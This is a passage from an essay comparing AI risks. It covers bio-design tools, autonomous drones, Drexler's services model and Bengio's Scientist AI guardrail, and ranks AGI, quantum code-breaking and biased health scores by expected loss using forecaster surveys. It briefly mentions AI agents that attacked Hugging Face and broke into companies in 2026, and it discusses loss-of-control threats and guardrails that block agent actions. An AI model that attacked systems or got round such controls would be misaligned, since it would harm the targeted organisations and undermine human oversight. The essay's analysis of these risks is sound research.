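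No publicly known attack has used a biological design model, but the possible harm includes a pandemic, which nobody could reverse. The harm is therefore far more uncertain than that of the health-care algorithm. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had safeguards. Many of the tools are free to download.

Most of the protection lies outside the models. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software sometimes missed them. The team had privately warned the software's makers, who updated it before publication. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The team did not make the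 proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

This shows that defenders can adapt if they hear of a weakness first. But screening protects people only where suppliers carry it out, and in 2025 no US law required all suppliers to screen. Screening also works best against sequences that resemble something known to be dangerous, and design models will get better at producing dangerous sequences that don't.

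### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Few cases that meet this definition are well documented. In 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and reported that forces had used them against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

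Partial autonomy is far more common. In Ukraine, a pilot often chooses the target and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming can cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the middle of each range, ten hits would take about 67 drones without the software and 13 with it. The software only has to recognise a vehicle and keep it in view, a much simpler task than designing a ring for a client.

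Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that governments seeking a treaty cite AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. No reliable count exists of the people such weapons have killed without a human decision. Armies have reasons to keep this secret, and investigators may not be able to tell from wreckage whether a person or a program made the final choice. AI certainly helps to kill people in war, but it is very uncertain how many of them would have lived if a person had made every decision.

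Software can spread a single mistake very widely. If a soldier mistakes a farmer's tractor for a military vehicle, the soldier beside him may notice, but 10,000 drones with the same faulty recognition software may all make that mistake. Defenders of these weapons argue that better aim spares bystanders, and a jammed drone that falls at random is dangerous too.

The obvious remedy is to require a person to approve each attack, or at least to limit where a weapon may act alone and what it may attack. States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they again failed to start treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 parties can block the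 rest. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

The states did agree that a group of experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate". The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Three days later, the committee's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

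Even under a binding treaty, armies would have a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone, because jamming can cut the radio link and an army that insists on a working link may lose to one that doesn't. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether a drone needs human approval, since a software update could remove the requirement overnight.

### When a general model does the narrow job

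Narrow and general systems are less separate than these cases make them seem. In Stray's trial, one of the alternative rankings used GPT-4o to judge whether a post challenged political stereotypes. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to score each post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content. Researchers can now describe what they want in a prompt, whereas a few years earlier they would have had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train a special classifier for each task.

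General models also operate narrow tools. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which GPT-4o agents, with some human guidance, planned a search for small antibody fragments against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose specialised programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote code to connect them. Human scientists then made and tested 92 designs, and two of the most promising bound to new variants. GPT-4o would have designed much worse fragments without tools like AlphaFold, which couldn't have planned the project themselves.

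This weakens Sandbrink's distinction between tools for novices and tools for experts. If a general model can run the expert's tool, a novice may get some of the benefit of both. It also makes regulation harder. A rule for medical software may miss a general chatbot that a hospital doctor uses to rank patients, and a safety test of the chatbot is unlikely to include that hospital's patients, so somebody still has to check each use, as Obermeyer's team did.

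### Building narrow systems instead of AGI

Some researchers think people could get most of the benefits of AGI without building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed treating advanced AI as a large collection of services. One service might design a part, another test it and a third check the cost, each with a limited task, budget and time. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without any single system needing lasting goals of its own.

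Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues proposed a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would not act or pursue goals, but it would have very broad knowledge, so it isn't narrow in the usual sense. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Because it would consider many theories, it should be less likely to be confidently wrong.

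Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, or act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability of serious harm before each of the agent's actions, and a separate program would block the action if that probability was too high. This might have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, if Scientist AI had identified the target as real.

Both proposals mainly address loss of control. They would do much less about misuse, since a malicious user can ask a service or a Scientist AI for help. They would do nothing about the biased health-care algorithm, which had no goals and a single task. People can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having another program carry out each answer.

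Economic pressure is a more serious obstacle. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will outcompete those that only advise. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and each takes an AI one minute to do and a person ten minutes to review. The AI would finish in 50 minutes alone, but would take more than nine hours with review. Branwen also argued that agents can become more capable because they can choose which experiments to run and which data to learn from.

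Developments since then mostly support Branwen, because companies now sell general models as agents. Drexler's picture is still partly right, since many products divide a job among several models with limited permissions, and a bank has good reason to prefer a payment system that can only make payments. Companies already have a commercial reason to add restrictions that prevent costly mistakes for their customers, but they have much less reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

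A guardrail suits this market better than a ban on agents, because a company can add one without giving up the agent. But if the guardrail wrongly blocks one safe action in a thousand, an agent that takes 2,000 actions on a job would stop about twice, and customers would press the company to loosen it. Unless a law or an agreement between companies sets how strict guardrails must be, the company with the least cautious one will have the fastest product.

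## Methods for ranking the risks, and what they give

AGI doesn't exist yet but could kill millions of people. A quantum computer that can break codes may be only a few years away, but there is a known remedy for that threat. Biased health-care scores have already deprived patients of care. Analysts usually compare such different risks by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. By that measure, AGI ranks first unless its chance of causing a catastrophe is very small. But the risk with the largest expected loss isn't always the best one to spend more money on.

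### From expected loss to priority

For a technology that doesn't exist yet, the calculation has three parts:

expected loss = chance that it arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does × severity

Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving by some date and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths. There is a 99% chance that nobody would die, but planners can use the expected loss to compare this risk with one that is certain to kill 10,000 people. For AGI, this calculation leaves out harm from weaker systems, such as the agents that broke into companies in 2026, so a full account would have to add that harm separately.

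Expected loss doesn't say what extra effort would achieve. If astronomers found that a nearby star was about to explode and sterilise the Earth, the expected loss would be enormous, but no amount of money would reduce it. Spending also tends to bring diminishing returns, because the first researchers on a problem can take the easiest projects. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, therefore uses a formula with three factors, called scale, tractability and neglectedness:

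good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because an extra $10 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $100 million but only 0.1% for one that spends $10 billion.

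### A worked comparison

All the inputs in this table are illustrative, and several are invented. They cover the period to 2070, and severity is measured in deaths. A quantum computer would do mostly financial damage, so the table treats each $5 million lost as equivalent to one death, and a $5 trillion loss as equivalent to a million deaths.

| | AGI | Quantum code-breaking | Biased health-care score |
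|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it arrives | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of the harm if it does | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Severity | 800 million | 1 million | 40,000 |
| **Expected loss** | **24 million** | **90,000** | **40,000** |
| Loss removed by 1% more spending | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| **Loss prevented by an extra $10 million** | **12,000** | **27** | **2,000** |

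AGI's expected loss is 600 times that of the biased health-care score, but extra money spent on AGI risk prevents only six times as much loss as the same amount spent on the score. The gap is smaller because auditors know how to find and correct a biased score, and few people are paying them to do it. Quantum code-breaking drops from second place when ranked by expected loss to last when ranked by the loss extra money would prevent, because organisations are already paying for new encryption. It would overtake the health-care score only if harm were certain and the damage were ten times as great.

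The next table changes only the two probabilities for AGI. The sceptic's probability that AGI arrives is the superforecasters' median from a winter 2022–23 survey, reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The other new inputs are invented.

| | AGI arrives | Catastrophe if it does | Expected loss | Prevented by an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 13% | 0.1% | 104,000 | 52 |
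| Middle case | 60% | 5% | 24 million | 12,000 |
| Worried expert | 95% | 20% | 152 million | 76,000 |

For the sceptic, AGI still has the largest expected loss, but only by a small margin, and auditing health-care scores is a far better use of extra money. For the worried expert, AGI ranks well ahead on both expected loss and the value of extra spending.

Most of this difference comes from the chance of catastrophe. Changing only the middle case's chance of arrival to the sceptic's value still leaves extra spending on AGI preventing 2,600 deaths, more than the audits do. Changing only the chance of catastrophe to the sceptic's value reduces the figure to 240. The sceptic's and the worried expert's estimates differ by a factor of seven for the chance that AGI arrives, and by a factor of 200 for the chance of catastrophe if it does. In the middle case, AGI no longer ranks first if the chance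 of catastrophe is below about 0.8%.

Tractability and neglectedness can also reverse the ranking. AGI would only tie with the audits if safety research were a sixth as effective as the table assumes, or if the world already spent $6 billion on it. Someone can therefore think AGI is very dangerous and still reasonably give money to something else.

### What forecasters say about catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about several hazards, including AI. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Hadshar sets the superforecasters' medians beside the estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* (2020):

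| Hazard | Kills over 10% of people by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

Ord's estimates should be higher than the superforecasters' because they cover twenty more years and include any permanent loss of humanity's potential. But this can't explain all the differences, since Ord puts the risk from engineered pathogens at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at one-seventh.

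The superforecasters' ranking depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. Which risk has the higher expected death toll depends on how many people die in the catastrophes that humanity survives. If those kill just 10% of people on average, AI has the higher toll, at about 44 million expected deaths to 37 million. If they kill more than about 14%, nuclear weapons have the higher toll. AI ranks first again if the toll includes the future generations that extinction would prevent.

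AI experts were much more worried than superforecasters, with median estimates of 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, notes that nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%. Experts and superforecasters therefore both rated extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, though the experts' estimates were roughly eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

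After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster said 1% and the median AI expert 6%. Multiplying the superforecasters' 1% by their 13% chance that AGI arrives, and by eight billion deaths, gives an expected loss of about 10 million deaths. Under the table's assumptions about spending, an extra $10 million would then prevent 5,200 deaths, still more than the audits would. A much lower estimate would reverse this ranking. Hadshar lists one by Fodor of 0.0005% by 2120, which implies an expected loss of 40,000 deaths, the same as for the health-care score.

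The organisers also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers between the hazards, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, superforecasters at the end of the tournament gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI deserved less money in total than nuclear risk but was more underfunded, a distinction that neglectedness is meant to capture.

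The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer forecasts from LEAP, the institute's expert panel. In May and June 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. For a slow scenario, in which AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert put this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For a rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 5% and 10%. Even that 10% is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave. The median expert attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

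The panelists thought smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, neither of which requires AGI.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey covered far more researchers but used a less precise question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median answer was about 5%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

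### The missing estimate for quantum computing

None of these exercises gives a probability of catastrophe from quantum computing. The tournament had questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters, and quantum computing came up only because some forecasters thought it might speed up AI. AI Impacts asked only about AI, so its survey can't rank AI against other risks. LEAP compared AI with all causes combined.

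Ord's table has no row for quantum computing either. It would fall under either unforeseen human-made risks, which he puts at 1 in 30, or other human-made risks, which he puts at 1 in 50. His 10% for AI covers only systems that pursue the wrong goals, so it excludes the risk of a dictator using a system that obeys him. The harms that researchers have measured from biased scores and feed ranking are far below the thresholds these surveys set for a catastrophe.

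No panel of forecasters has compared the dangers of AGI and quantum computing, so the claim that AGI is more dangerous rests on reasoning about what each technology could do. That reasoning is fairly strong, because a quantum computer that can break encryption would threaten secrets, payments and computer systems but has no obvious way to kill a large share of humanity.

### What the public fears

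One American survey did ask about threats from both technologies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,022 adults in June 2025, and Smeltz and El Baz, in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, report how many saw each of five threats as critical:

| Threat | Called critical |
|---|---|
| AI-generated misinformation | 62% |
| Loss of personal privacy and data security | 58% |
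| Hostile actors decrypting critical data infrastructure | 51% |
| Job losses | 45% |
| Concentration of power among tech companies | 41% |

The list did not include AGI or extinction, so the results can't show whether Americans think AGI is more dangerous than quantum computing. Only 21% of respondents were at least somewhat familiar with quantum computing, compared with 64% for AI. Of those who knew something about quantum computing, 64% called decryption a critical threat, but that group is about 215 people, with a margin of error of roughly seven points.

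Americans have since become more worried about AI. In July 2026, 39% said its benefits were not worth the risks, up from 27% a year earlier (El Baz and Bach, 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). The 2025 question also covered quantum computing, which may explain part of the rise. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A computer scientist at the university said people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm.

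Public opinion is a poor guide to the size of a risk, especially when four in five people don't know the technology. It is more useful for judging how tractable a risk is, because a government can more easily pass a law that voters already want. In the 2026 Chicago Council survey, 52% of respondents thought there was too little regulation of technologies like AI, and 15% thought there was too much.

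### What the formulas leave out

The formulas don't include the date by which each remedy must be ready. An average over the years to 2070 leaves out the deadline for replacing vulnerable encryption. Extra money may greatly help a hospital that replaces its encryption in 2027 but do nothing to protect records that a spy copied in 2026.

An early date for AGI makes catastrophe more likely soon, but it also makes slow remedies useless. A research programme that needs ten years can't help if AGI arrives in 2028, so people who expect AGI very soon should favour measures that work within months, such as better monitoring inside AI companies. Someone who expects it in 2057 has good reason to train new researchers.

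Reversibility also matters, because people can wait for better evidence if they can undo a mistake. Nobody can undo an extinction, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence than usual. Waiting to see how AI turns out is sensible only if people can recover from the first serious failure.

One risk can also make another worse. In the forum discussion *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?* (Eevee, 2022), one participant quoted Ord's estimate that about a tenth of existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. A tenth of Ord's one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% for nuclear war itself, because a war could also lead to engineered plagues or reckless AI development. Comparing hazards separately leaves out this wider benefit of preventing a great-power war. It also leaves out AI's effect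 on encryption, where a new attack may force some organisations to migrate twice.

The ranking can also depend on the period. Another participant in that discussion, weeatquince, named nuclear war as the greatest existential risk over the following one to three years and AI over the following four to 20. Beyond 50 years, weeatquince expected the greatest risk to be something nobody had thought of yet.

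### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Some critics think expected loss gives absurd results when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save 10^20 lives in return. Even if you give this one chance in a trillion of being true, the expected benefit is 100 million lives, so by this method you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If the same reasoning supports work on AGI, the critics count that against the work.

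The comparison with Pascal's mugging is weak because the forecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction, 0.38% or about one in 260, is not tiny. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year, and few people consider that absurdly cautious. The worked comparison also counted only people alive today, whereas an argument that relies on trillions of future lives is much closer to the mugging.

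But the objection is stronger against the value of a single donation. In the middle case, the chance of an AGI catastrophe by 2070 is 3%, and an extra $10 million lowers it by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 67,000. In the sceptic's case, the reduction is about one in 15 million. A donor can be fairly confident of helping somebody by paying for audits, but will almost certainly make no difference by giving to AGI safety.

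One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. By that rule, a donor in the middle case should reject a $10 million grant. But seven such grants together would reduce the risk by about one in 9,500, so a donor following the rule would fund all seven as a group after rejecting each one separately. A threshold therefore makes sense only for the combined effort of everyone working on a problem, and in the middle case the risk reduction from that effort is well above Buffon's threshold.

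### Probabilities too weak to multiply

A more serious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities well enough to multiply them. Mandel points out that there are no similar past events from which to calculate how often AGI causes extinction. Estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when they changed the question's format and examples.

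Forecasts about separate hazards may be inconsistent with each other. In July 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated the probability that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to each of several causes. Mandel reports estimates of 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These add up to 109%, which is possible only if some catastrophes are counted under more than one cause. Different people answered each question, and nobody had to make the answers consistent.

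Discussion didn't resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of debate in the tournament, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had changed the other group's views much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025, so their records don't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

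Another approach is to choose an option that does reasonably well whichever view is right. One rule for doing this is to minimise regret, the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. Suppose a foundation has $20 million and doesn't know whether the sceptic or the worried expert is right. The table uses the earlier figures and the assumption that twice the money prevents twice as many deaths.

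| Choice | Deaths prevented if the sceptic is right | Deaths prevented if the worried expert is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on AGI safety | 104 | 152,000 | 3,896 |
| All on audits | 4,000 | 4,000 | 148,000 |
| Half on each | 2,052 | 78,000 | 74,000 |

The rule favours AGI safety without using any probability that either person is right. A foundation that insisted on preventing at least 1,000 deaths in either case would instead split the money or pay for audits. The result also depends on which cases are included. Michael Nielsen worries that safety work could bring dangerous systems sooner, which suggests a third case in which the $20 million causes 152,000 deaths instead of preventing them. The largest regret from spending everything on AGI safety is then 156,000, and splitting the money becomes the best of the three choices, with a largest regret of 78,000.

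These rules are useful when people can't agree on probabilities, but planners must still judge which disasters to include. If they include every imaginable one, they could regret any choice in some scenario, and if they leave out the unlikely ones, they have already made a rough estimate of probability. The rules are most useful for finding measures that help in many cases. For example, properly isolating AI tests from the internet is cheap and useful even to someone who thinks AGI is a century away.

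### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

A third objection is political. Critics of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, say that its focus on speculative AI disasters draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If they are right, publicity about AGI causes a harm that none of the formulas include.

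Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they saw, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

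Hoes described the catastrophic scenarios as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this makes the result more credible, because any bias would have favoured the critics.

The experiments are good evidence of what people worry about just after reading a headline, but they don't measure the effects of years of news coverage or how politicians and funders behave. A person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has to divide its hearing time and a foundation has to divide its money. To test for distraction in these institutions, researchers would have to compare budgets and laws before and after attention to existential risk increased.

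Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. Campaigners who want action on extreme risks may therefore win more support for stricter oversight of AI companies by talking about harms that voters already recognise, though the laws they propose would also need to cover the dangers of more capable systems.
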